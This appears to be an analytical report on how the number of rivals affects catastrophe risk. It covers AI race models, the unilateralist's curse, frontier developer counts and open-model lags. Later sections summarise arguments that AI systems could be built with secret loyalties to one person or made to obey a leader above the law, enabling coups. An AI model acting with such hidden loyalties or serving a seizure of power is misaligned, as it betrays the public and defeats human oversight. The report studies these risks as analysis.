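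The direction of the model's results is more informative than its percentages, because other inputs would give very different numbers. If full speed carried a 25 percent risk, the hurdle for three developers at that speed would be 1.7 percent a month instead of 8.3. If the contest were half as decisive, the risk with three developers would fall from 75 to 49 percent, a slightly larger drop than removing one developer would produce. When the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes developers choose the assumed speed.

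### When every newcomer adds its own hazard

In the main case, total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. Each developer therefore becomes less dangerous whenever another joins, even though it still runs the same computers at the same speed. This assumption isolates how the number of developers affects their incentives, but it is an odd description of how accidents happen.

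Gan also considers the case in which each developer's own hazard stays fixed, at a third of the three-developer total. A developer's delay then removes the same amount of hazard however many rivals it has, and the hurdle becomes

3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

This is highest with three developers. When a fourth and a fifth join, each developer has less reason to hurry, because the prize makes up less of its expected payoff. But more developers are adding to the risk of disaster.

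| Developers | Hurdle if total hazard is fixed | Risk | Hurdle if each developer's hazard is fixed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% a month | 53% | 7.5% a month | 51–60% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 75% | 8.3% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 81% | 8.0% | 76–84% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 81% | 7.5% | 83–90% |

The ranges in the last column are this report's own bounds, calculated from Gan's figures for three developers moving at different speeds. With five developers, each faces the same hurdle as with two and so moves at the same speed, but the five together produce two and a half times as much cumulative hazard. Gan warns that the rise in total risk is a numerical result for these inputs, not a general theorem.

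Both versions assume that every newcomer brings its own computing power, whereas the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assumes a fixed pool. Risk rises with the number of competitors in both models, so having newcomers bring their own resources is not enough to make a larger field safe.

### Why the two models disagree

In both models, each competitor loses everything in a disaster, no matter how many others the disaster hurts. The models differ in how much one competitor's decision changes the danger. In Polborn's model, a player that goes beyond the common level raises the risk by the full amount, whether it has one rival or nine. In Gan's main case, with N developers, one that speeds up alone adds only 1/N of the hazard that all of them would add by speeding up together, so its own restraint seems to achieve less the more rivals it has.

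One change to Polborn's model is enough to reverse his result. Suppose that the risk depends on the average x instead of the highest, so that one player's increase adds only one Nth as much danger. The equilibrium risk r then satisfies

r/(1 − r) = απ × ((N − 1)/N) / (1 + π/N)

The comparison of the two versions below uses π = 0.1 and α = 1, meaning that a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. These are also the author's calculations.

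| Players | Risk set by the highest x | Risk set by the average x |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 8.2% |

The same effect explains much of the danger in Gan's scenario. If each of the three developers counted its own hazard as though it were the whole industry's, the hurdle would fall from 8.3 to 2.75 percent a month and the risk from 75 to 33 percent. If instead speed had no effect on who won the prize, the risk would fall to 12 percent. The dilution of hazard and the contest for the prize strengthen each other, because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives every benefit of speed three times as much weight. Without the dilution, the hurdle would also hardly depend on the number of developers, staying between 2.5 and 2.8 percent a month for two to five of them.

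### When rivals can slow down and speed up again

Competitors in these models choose a level of caution or speed and keep to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change speed at any moment, including by pausing and later resuming. Safety measures improve at a steady rate g, expressed as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster is possible only when either firm's capabilities exceed what the safety measures can handle. It would end both firms' profits, and its likelihood rises or stays the same as the leading firm moves further ahead of the safety measures.

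Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at top speed, with pacing, in which they advance together only as fast as safety does. At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate b. Suppose the yearly hazard is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. There are then two thresholds:

- Below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. Two level firms that race instead of pacing gain (1 − g)(a − b) in profit growth, which is more than the hazard costs them.
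- Above (1 − g)a, racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium. A firm in the lead would rather wait for safety to catch up, even if its rival kept racing.

Between the two thresholds, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.

For example, suppose a is 20 percent a year, b is 10 percent and safety improves at half the firms' top speed. The thresholds are then 5 and 10 percent a year.

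| Yearly hazard when ahead of safety | What two level firms can sustain | Chance of disaster within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Racing but not permanent pacing | 26% |
| 8% | Either | 55% if they race, 0 if they pace |
| 12% | Pacing but not constant racing | 0 if they pace |

A more dangerous technology may therefore cause fewer disasters, because firms take it seriously enough to slow down. At 3 percent a year, the firms themselves expect to gain from racing, but racing can still be reckless because of the harm to everybody else, which the firms in this model ignore. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about losses to society would find it easier to pace.

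Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that advances for some time before its rival finds out can build a lasting lead. But the danger itself can also hold firms back, so the delay in discovery that pacing can withstand rises sharply with the hazard. In the example, with future profits discounted at 15 percent a year, firms facing a hazard of 6 percent can sustain pacing only if each discovers the other's progress within about 2.1 years. At 8 percent the limit is about 8.2 years, and above 10 percent firms can sustain pacing however long discovery takes.

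Participants in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han also tended to match their rivals. To interpret this, the researchers built an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread. In their reference case, always choosing unsafe development did best when the maximum risk was 10 percent. At 60 percent, the best strategy was to start unsafely and then copy the rival, and at 90 percent it was to start safely and then copy. This resembles the shift from racing to mutual restraint as danger grows. However, the model fit people's choices only when it included a lot of random behaviour. Players in the experiment also risked only their own earnings.

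Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms. A simple extension suggests that adding firms could make pacing more attractive without making racing less stable. If a third firm also lowered each rival's profits by 10 percent a year, three firms racing level with one another would have no profit growth (20 − 2 × 10). The lower threshold would fall from 5 percent to zero, so firms could sustain pacing even at a hazard of 3 percent. The upper threshold would stay at 10 percent, because it depends only on the leader's own growth, so racing would remain possible. This assumes that all three firms see one another's progress immediately, which becomes harder as the number of firms grows.

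### The assumptions that decide the direction

Three assumptions largely determine whether more competitors raise or lower the risk in these models, and they can have opposing effects at the same time. For instance, in the version of Gan's model with a fixed hazard for each developer, adding a fourth developer makes the others slightly more cautious but still increases the overall risk.

| Assumption | When more competitors can lower the risk | When more competitors tend to raise the risk |
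|---|---|---|
| Who can cause the disaster | All face the same unknown limit, so only the least restrained competitor matters (Polborn), or only the winner can do harm and each team knows only its own, widely varying capability (Armstrong and colleagues) | Each competitor adds a separate hazard of its own (Gan, with each developer's hazard fixed) |
| Whether newcomers divide resources or add to them | Newcomers bring their own talent and money, which makes a strong and careful winner more likely (Armstrong and colleagues, in the same case) | Competitors divide a fixed pool and put more of it into speed (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) |
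| Whether rivals dilute a competitor's responsibility | A competitor that goes further raises the risk by the full amount, however many rivals it has (Polborn) | A competitor controls only one Nth of the hazard, so its own restraint achieves less in a larger field (Gan, with total hazard fixed) |

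## How the chance of one reckless actor grows with numbers

Adding actors can raise the risk of disaster even if none of them competes with the others or reacts to them. If each of N actors independently takes a dangerous step with probability p, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

because nothing happens only if all N hold back. When p is 2 percent, the result is 4 percent for two actors, 33 percent for twenty and 87 percent for a hundred.

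When the chance that at least one actor acts recklessly is small, it is roughly N times p, where N is the number of actors and p is each one's chance of acting recklessly. Twenty actors are therefore as safe as two only if each is about a tenth as likely to act. In some models of races, each actor becomes more cautious as the number of rivals grows, but this lowers the overall risk only if p falls by a larger factor than N rises.

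### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that the problem arises even among actors who all want what is best for everyone. In one of their examples, any of twenty advanced nations could cool the earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead, cooling the whole planet.

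In one model, each actor's estimate of an act's value is the true value plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, so no actor is biased. But the act happens if even one actor goes ahead, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which is usually too high when there are many actors.

Suppose an act has a true value of −1, and the errors in actors' estimates of that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor who goes ahead whenever the estimate is above zero would wrongly do so 16 percent of the time. To keep the overall risk at 16 percent when more actors are able to act, each must require an estimate well above zero.

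| Actors able to act | Chance of the harmful act if each requires an estimate above 0 | Estimate each must require to restore 16% | Chance that an act worth +1 still happens at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 | 84% |
| 2 | 29% | 0.39 | 93% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.83 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 1.12 | 99.8% |

The last column shows that this extra caution need not prevent good acts. Ten cautious actors are no more likely than one ordinary actor to do something harmful, and less likely to miss something worthwhile. Without the extra caution, the chance that someone does the harmful act approaches certainty as the number of actors grows. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) proves that the only exception is when errors have an upper limit too small to make the act look good.

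Bostrom and his co-authors also give real examples, including the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done this in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did. He imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm, and rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

An altruist who misjudges an act is making a mistake rather than being reckless. Self-interest makes the problem worse. An actor that expects a private gain of 0.5 from the same act will go ahead whenever it estimates the act's value to everyone at above −0.5. One such actor goes ahead 31 percent of the time, and at least one of five does so 84 percent of the time.

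### Proposed remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position become less willing to act alone, and describe three ways to follow it.

The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. But this may be slow, the actors may not know who the others are, and some will still disagree afterwards. If the act is publishing dangerous information, sharing the evidence may itself cause the same harm.

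Actors who can't communicate can each assume their own estimate is the highest and ask what the act would be worth if that were true. Sensible bidders at an auction do the same, since winning suggests everyone else thought the item was worth less. If the true values of possible acts average zero and vary as much as the errors in the estimates, the best threshold for acting is an estimated value of 0.54 with two actors and about 1 with four.

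The actors can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to an existing institution or a majority vote. Even letting the tallest actor decide would remove the bias towards action. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

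Most of these remedies would work poorly for contenders for decisive power, because the contenders have reason to hide their work and don't all have the same goal. A vote also achieves little if the most determined contender intends to ignore the result.

### Whether careful actors would avoid the problem

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the problem depends on actors who reason badly. It applies Feddersen and Pesendorfer's (1998) result about juries to scientists who could each publish a dangerous paper. One scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes. If the others follow only their own impressions, their silence means they all think publication would be harmful, so a lone optimist should stay silent too.

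But if every optimist reasons this way, no one can tell from the others' silence what they think, and each has reason to trust their own impression again. In the equilibrium the post describes, a scientist who thinks the paper would do good publishes it only some of the time.

In the post's example, fifteen scientists each have an impression that is right 75 percent of the time, and the two possible errors are equally bad. A scientist with a favourable impression then publishes with probability 15 percent. A harmful paper is published about 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if everyone simply followed their impressions. With only two scientists the figure would be 44 percent, so adding more scientists beyond the second hardly changes the risk. A majority vote among the fifteen would let a harmful paper through less than 2 percent of the time.

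Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, gives another reason for optimism. If identical actors want the same outcome but can't communicate, the best strategy they could all adopt is also a Nash equilibrium, so nobody needs to enforce it.

Evidence on whether people reason this carefully is mixed. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports data from a bidding experiment by Holt and Sherman (1994). When winning suggested that a bidder had overestimated the item's value, participants bid 3.78 on average, while fully rational bidders would have bid about 3. When winning did not suggest this, they bid 2.03, very close to the rational bid of 2. By contrast, the post on rational unilateralists cites a study of federal auctions in which companies corrected well for the risk of overestimating. Companies that bid often can learn from overpaying,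 but an actor might attempt to seize decisive power only once.

### The case for acting alone

Hornbein (2020) argues in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* that acting alone has usually benefited society, citing Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler among many examples. Habit, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from defying the majority, so a general principle of conformity would mostly slow progress. Hornbein accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need particular caution, but thinks altruists acting alone are at most a minor part of the danger there.

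Bostrom and his co-authors concede much of the historical point, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from some excess independent action. In the 2013 version, they add that humanity's many gambles on science may amount to one large bet that happened to pay off. They also acknowledge that conformity could help hold together a harmful group, such as a cartel of mafia bosses that any one boss could break up by leaving.

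We can learn little from history about gambles that could destroy everyone, because nobody would be left to record a failure. But Hornbein's remark about weapons is plausible. The actors most likely to seek decisive power will often expect to gain from it personally, and advice to well-meaning people will not restrain them.

### When judgements are alike

The formula assumes that each actor decides independently. In the earlier example, independent errors give a 58 percent chance that someone commits the harmful act with five actors, and an 82 percent chance with ten. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, those chances fall to 41 and 54 percent. If all the actors make exactly the same error, the chance stays at 16 percent however many actors there are.

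Correlation can also limit the total risk. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that events make a bold attack look attractive. Nobody attacks unless this happens, and if it does, each actor independently has a 20 percent chance of attacking. Each actor's overall chance of attacking is still 2 percent, but the chance of at least one attack is 3.6 percent with two actors and 9.9 percent with twenty, and it can never exceed 10 percent. The drawback is that attacks come in groups, with four of the twenty actors attacking on average when conditions favour it.

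Actors often think alike because they rely on the same advice. In an example from *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014), everyone follows the opinion of the same hundred people, so adding more followers doesn't change the chance of a wrong decision. Actors may also learn from watching one another. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) shows that one person's repeated choice makes others more likely to choose the same thing, even when it is wrong. Both restraint and recklessness can therefore spread when other actors can see them.

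### Consent, vetoes and undoing the damage

Adding actors has a different effect when an act needs the consent of several. Suppose five actors judge an act with the same errors as before, and it goes ahead only if enough of them approve.

| Approvals needed out of five | Chance that an act worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that an act worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 18% | 99.7% |
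| 3 | 3% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 42% |

Requiring one more approval removes most of the danger with almost no downside. Requiring all five creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic actor decides for everyone. In the formal terms of *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024), whoever proposes a project must convince the "pivotal agent", the least willing one. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) extends the problem to individuals who can block an initiative on a group's behalf.

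A rule that requires everyone's consent also has to last. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) points out that an agreement between states needs every party's signature to begin, but that any one party can usually withdraw. If twenty states agree not to build a weapon and each has a 2 percent chance of withdrawing each year, the chance that at least one withdraws in a given year is again 33 percent.

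Others may also be able to stop an act after it has begun, or repair the damage. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions often make individual misjudgements harmless in this way. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually send it on for testing, because later stages are meant to catch such dangers. Armstrong also thinks a single city is unlikely to start cooling the planet against the world's wishes, since governments have learned to negotiate over such matters.

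Armstrong finds the curse most serious for rare but extreme dangers, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and considers future AI an example of all three. Bids for decisive power are especially hard to correct because other actors have to stop the bidder before it succeeds. They also can't undo a shared disaster if it is large enough.

### When a few actors are unusually eager

Actors differ in how likely they are to attack, and for a given average, these differences raise the chance of at least one attack. If twenty actors each have a 2 percent chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack is 33 percent. If one of them has a 40 percent chance and the rest have none, the average is still 2 percent, but the chance of at least one attack is 40 percent.

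Adding actors also makes it more likely that the group includes an extreme one. Polborn's finding that two competitors are the worst case does not account for this, because his comparison keeps the most eager player's valuation of the prize fixed as the number of players grows. That valuation determines the risk for the whole group.

Suppose instead that each new player has a 10 percent chance of being eager, meaning that it values the prize at 1, the same weight it gives to avoiding the disaster. Otherwise it values the prize at 0.05. Decisiveness (α) is 3, and the lowest sustainable risk again follows from Polborn's general condition, with π as the highest valuation in the group. The expected risk is the average of the risks with and without an eager player, weighted by the probability of each case. The figures below are this report's calculations, not Polborn's.

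| Players | Chance of at least one eager player | Risk if there is one | Risk if there is none | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 33% | 3.5% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 29% | 2.5% | 13% |
| 10 | 65% | 21% | 1.8% | 15% |
| 20 | 88% | 16% | 1.3% | 14% |
| 50 | 99% | 11% | 0.9% | 11% |

Polborn's effect is still present, since the risk in both middle columns falls as the number of players grows. But the chance that at least one player is eager more than triples between two players and ten, and this increase outweighs Polborn's effect. The expected risk peaks at about thirteen players. By then at least one player is probably eager, so adding more mainly reduces each player's incentive to take risks.

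The number of players at which risk peaks depends on how common eager players are. If each player had an even chance of being eager, the expected risk would be 26 percent with two players, 28 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. These calculations also assume that the players know how eager the most eager one is. If they had to guess, they might loosen their restrictions to keep up with an eager rival that didn't exist.

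## How advanced AI could change the number of contenders

Advanced AI could reduce or increase the number of actors with a real chance of gaining decisive power. The most capable systems cost so much that few organisations can afford to build them, but other developers match them within months. AI could also let a few people inside a company or government attempt something that used to require the support of thousands.

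### How many developers are near the front

Nobody can count contenders directly, so a natural start is to count frontier developers, which build the most capable AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from over 50 tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In June 2026 the leading model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, with 161.3 points. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points can be roughly converted into time. Epoch's scores for June give the following counts.

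| Distance behind the leader | Approximate time | Companies with a model that close |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 weeks | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| 7 points | 6 months | 4 (also Google and Meta) |
| 14 points | 1 year | at least 9 (also Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and xAI) |

The boundaries are blurry because each score has a margin of error of several points, and companies have released stronger models since June. A good score also doesn't give a company a real chance of decisive power.

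The leading AI model changes often. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, and no later model led for 100. But a new leading model can come from the same company as the last one. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI's models led for most of the time from August 2025 to June 2026, although Google's Gemini 3 Pro interrupted them for about three weeks. Some new leaders also beat the previous one by less than the margin of error.

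### Costs, export controls and growing leads

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure for 2026. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators could spend $1,163 billion in 2027.

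Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, predicts that rising costs will reduce the number of frontier projects. It compares frontier AI to a natural monopoly, because a developer pays an enormous amount up front but little to serve each extra customer. If a model costs $10 billion to develop, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while a company with 10 million has to recover $1,000.

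Turning money into computing power also takes time. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. A well-funded newcomer would still have to wait for chips, buildings and electricity.

Investors may eventually refuse to fund AI spending. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report. A year earlier, they had $36.4 billion left over. Yet SpaceX has joined the spending race despite the high costs, and plans to spend $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027.

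A developer does not have to own its data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two best models in June, but neither is among the four big spenders. Both rent much of their computing power, so a few owners can support a larger number of developers. The owners could also reduce the number of developers by refusing to rent to them.

Export controls are meant to keep rival states from catching up. American rules bar companies from selling or shipping the most advanced chips directly to Chinese firms, but do not stop those firms from using such chips remotely, according to LaC News24. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The lag is consistent with the controls working, but the figures cannot show how much of it the controls cause, because they include no period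 before the main controls began in October 2022.

AI that speeds up its own development could also leave most competitors behind. Suppose one developer is four months ahead of another, and automating AI research triples the speed of progress. The leader automates first, and in the four months before the follower does the same, it makes as much progress as would previously have taken a year. Both then move at triple speed, so the follower stays four months behind, but the gap in progress is three times as large as before.

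Faster research therefore widens the leader's advantage in capability but doesn't lengthen its lead in months. To lengthen that lead, the leader has to hold its rivals back or gain resources they lack. Forethought suggests that a leader could buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage their projects. A government could also merge its country's developers into a single project, which Forethought thinks could create a lead of many years.

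### Open models, falling prices and copying

A company that releases an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026. An earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so the gap doesn't appear to be closing.

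Epoch AI's estimate that open models lag by four months is generous to them, because it counts an open model as having caught up once the older leading model is no longer better by a statistically significant margin. The lag rises to six months if the open model has to score higher. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best systems.

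Skill at breaking into computer systems is closer to a source of power than a general score is. Estimates of this skill come from Epoch and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open and closed models, overall, January–May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Open and closed models, hacking, with an open model from June 2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months |
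| Open and closed models, hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*) | 6–7 months |
| Chinese and American models, overall, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months |

AISI's range is narrower than the 6 to 10 months it measured for earlier open models. The June model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that it was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

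Running these models is also getting cheaper. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. In October 2026, it reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

Cheap open models probably add more actors able to do serious harm than contenders for decisive power. A harmful attack may need only one copy of a model, but outcompeting every other actor in research and weapons development would take many copies. A group with a thousandth of the leader's chips can run only a thousandth as many copies of the same model. Open models are more likely to make a contender of an actor that already has large data centres, as a state or a cloud company may.

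Someone who steals a finished model avoids the cost of training it but still needs chips to run it and researchers to improve it. A thief that took the leader's newest model every six months would never fall more than six months behind, even if it did no research. A company can also use distillation, training its own model on a better model's answers. This usually requires only access to the better model, so guarding the stored file doesn't prevent it.

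### Why the same lag can matter more when progress is faster

If AI capability doubles every D months, the leader's system is 2^(L/D) times as capable as that of an actor L months behind. With a four-month lag, the leader's system is twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
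|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 3.4 | 128 |

If an actor needs at least a quarter of the leader's capability to be a contender, all three followers qualify when capability doubles every four months. When it doubles every month, only the follower seven weeks behind qualifies, so there are fewer contenders even though nobody's lag has changed.

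These figures are illustrative and assume that followers speed up as much as the leader does, and that power rises in proportion to capability. If power rose only with the square root of capability, the factor of 16 would shrink to 4. If power depended on crossing a threshold, such as being able to find every enemy submarine, even a small lead could matter enormously.

The leader also needs time to use its advantage. If a decisive weapon takes two years to build after AI has designed it, a rival four months behind can finish its own four months after the leader does, and has to survive only those four months. A short lead is much more valuable if AI speeds up factories as well as research.

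The same lag in months can come to represent more progress. According to Epoch AI, growth in the top score on its index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, so four months of progress has since added almost twice as many points. Nobody knows how much power a point represents, so the index can't be used to measure the difference in power that a lag creates.

### Whether AI could give anyone decisive power

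This section assumes that a large enough lead in AI could give its holder decisive power. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people might gain a decisive strategic advantage. That depends largely on how long the machine takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the transition takes days, a rival two months behind will still be far below the leader when it ends. If it takes decades, several projects will probably advance together.

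A seven-week lead would therefore be enough only if the transition were very fast or the leader extended it. The leader would also have to be able and willing to turn intelligence into control over the physical world.

In a later piece for Forethought, Davidson described a slower route to decisive power, in which one country outgrows the rest without attacking anyone. AI and robots could build more AI and robots, so that a larger economy grows faster. The leader's share of the world economy would then keep rising, whereas shares stay constant if all countries grow at the same rate.

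In the earlier example of three states with strengths of 40, 35 and 25, the strongest would lose if it attacked now. Suppose instead that it waits, and that each state's yearly growth rate is a tenth of a percent per unit of strength, so the three start out growing at 4, 3.5 and 2.5 percent.

| Years from now | Strongest state | Second | Third | Strongest state's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 40% |
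| 10 | 67 | 54 | 33 | 43% |
| 18 | 143 | 95 | 45 | 50.5% |
| 24 | 1,000 | 219 | 63 | 78% |

After about 18 years, the strongest state is stronger than the other two together. The calculation assumes that technology doesn't spread between the states and that they don't pool their resources. It also assumes that the weaker states do nothing while their chance of winning disappears. Those weaker states have the same reason for preventive war as Copeland's declining powers, so a state that only wants to grow could still provoke an attack.

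Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful technologies take decades to change the world. A new AI method may appear quickly, but companies, armies and public institutions need time to reorganise around it. If this is right, rivals would have years to respond to a lead in the laboratory.

Physical bottlenecks also limit how much AI can speed up a leader. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work of developing a weapon instantly, but the remaining 10 percent, such as testing and building factories, takes as long as before. The project then goes only ten times as fast, however intelligent the AI becomes. A hundredfold speedup would require AI to eliminate 99 percent of the original time.

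Nuclear retaliation is probably the most serious obstacle to gaining decisive power. If a rival has 1,000 warheads and an attack destroys 99 percent of them, ten survive. Even at 99.9 percent, one survives on average. To prevent retaliation, the leader would have to find the rival's submarines and mobile missiles almost simultaneously or intercept nearly everything the rival launched, and it could never fully rehearse the attack. An AI system that is good at planning can't make the attack safe if the leader doesn't know where the submarines are.

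But nuclear weapons protect a state much better against conquest than against being outgrown economically. A government's threat to retaliate if an enemy tries to destroy it is much more credible than a threat to start a nuclear war because a rival's economy has doubled. The growing state might also become rich enough to build defences that remove its rivals' ability to retaliate. It would hold decisive power only if it built those defences or its rivals gave in without a fight.

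The sceptics have the stronger case against a sudden takeover based on a lead of a few weeks, but their case is weaker if one actor can keep a growing advantage for many years. Leaders who believe that the first to build advanced AI will win everything have a reason to race, even if they are wrong.

### Contenders inside a state

An actor that doesn't lead a great power could still become a contender by seizing one. Forethought argues that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, take over a country, including an established democracy. The most likely candidates are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. The argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers.

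A coup today needs many people's cooperation. Soldiers have to follow orders, civil servants have to run the government, and workers have to keep the economy going. Suppose a coup requires 50 officers, each of whom has a 10 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that none of them refuses is 0.5 percent. If AI systems replaced 45 of the officers, that chance would rise to 59 percent, and if they replaced all 50, there would be no officers left to refuse.

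This treats each officer's decision as independent, but Forethought points out that soldiers in mature democracies stay loyal partly because they expect others to. The plotters would not have to automate the whole army, either. Some coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out.

Forethought describes three ways in which AI could take the place of human supporters:

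- An institution's AI systems could openly put one leader's orders above the law. A head of state might demand this from military robots, especially in a crisis that left little time for safeguards.
- AI systems could be secretly loyal to one person. A company's chief executive could have AI researchers build this loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to their successors, including some that the army later bought.
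- A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to hack an army's robots, design its own weapons or plan a conventional seizure of power.

Secret loyalties are still difficult to create. Developers can already train AI systems to deceive their users, but the deception is crude and easy to find, and hiding it in a major system would take a lot of technical work. Forethought expects this work to become easier once AI does most of the research, but acknowledges that detection methods will improve too.

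Advanced AI could greatly increase the number of contenders without changing the number of great powers. Suppose that in each of two great powers, the head of state, a military commander and three company leaders could attempt a coup. If each of these ten people has a 1 percent chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one tries is about 10 percent, compared with 2 percent if only the two heads of state could.

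Merging the companies would not necessarily reduce the risk. If each country had one AI project instead of three, the number of potential coup leaders would fall from ten to six. But the leader of the only project would have capabilities that nobody else could match, and no rival company could check the project's systems for secret loyalties. If this raised each potential leader's chance of attempting a coup to 2 percent, the chance of at least one attempt would rise to 11 percent. Forethought considers the risk significantly higher with a single project, and recommends that governments avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

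Taking over one country doesn't necessarily give someone decisive power over the world. Someone who seized one of two evenly matched nuclear powers would still face the other. Forethought thinks that a coup in the country leading AI development could eventually give the coup's leaders control over the rest of the world, but this depends on whether that country could outgrow or disarm all the others. People able to seize a state are therefore contenders for decisive power only if that state is far enough ahead.

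### Rivals as a reason not to slow down

American officials and AI researchers spoke openly about the AI race in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter.

Bessent's argument depends on how long the pause would be. If Chinese models are seven months behind, American developers could stop for three months and still be about four months ahead. The argument is stronger against an indefinite pause, or if the lag is only four months, the low end of Epoch's range. It is weaker if Chinese developers rely on copying American models, because a pause would then slow them down too.

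Some people inside the leading companies instead saw the same rivalry as a reason for restraint. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called racing at all costs "absurd" given the stakes. He wrote that no company had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards self-improving AI. Axios describes a growing belief among executives and researchers that no company can safely slow the race on its own, so they want governments and others to restrain the whole field.

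These statements show how people explain or criticise the race, but not how much competition has changed what companies do. A company might blame its rivals for decisions it would have made anyway to earn more money. Better evidence would be a developer cutting its safety testing short when a rival was about to release a model, but completing it when no rival was close.

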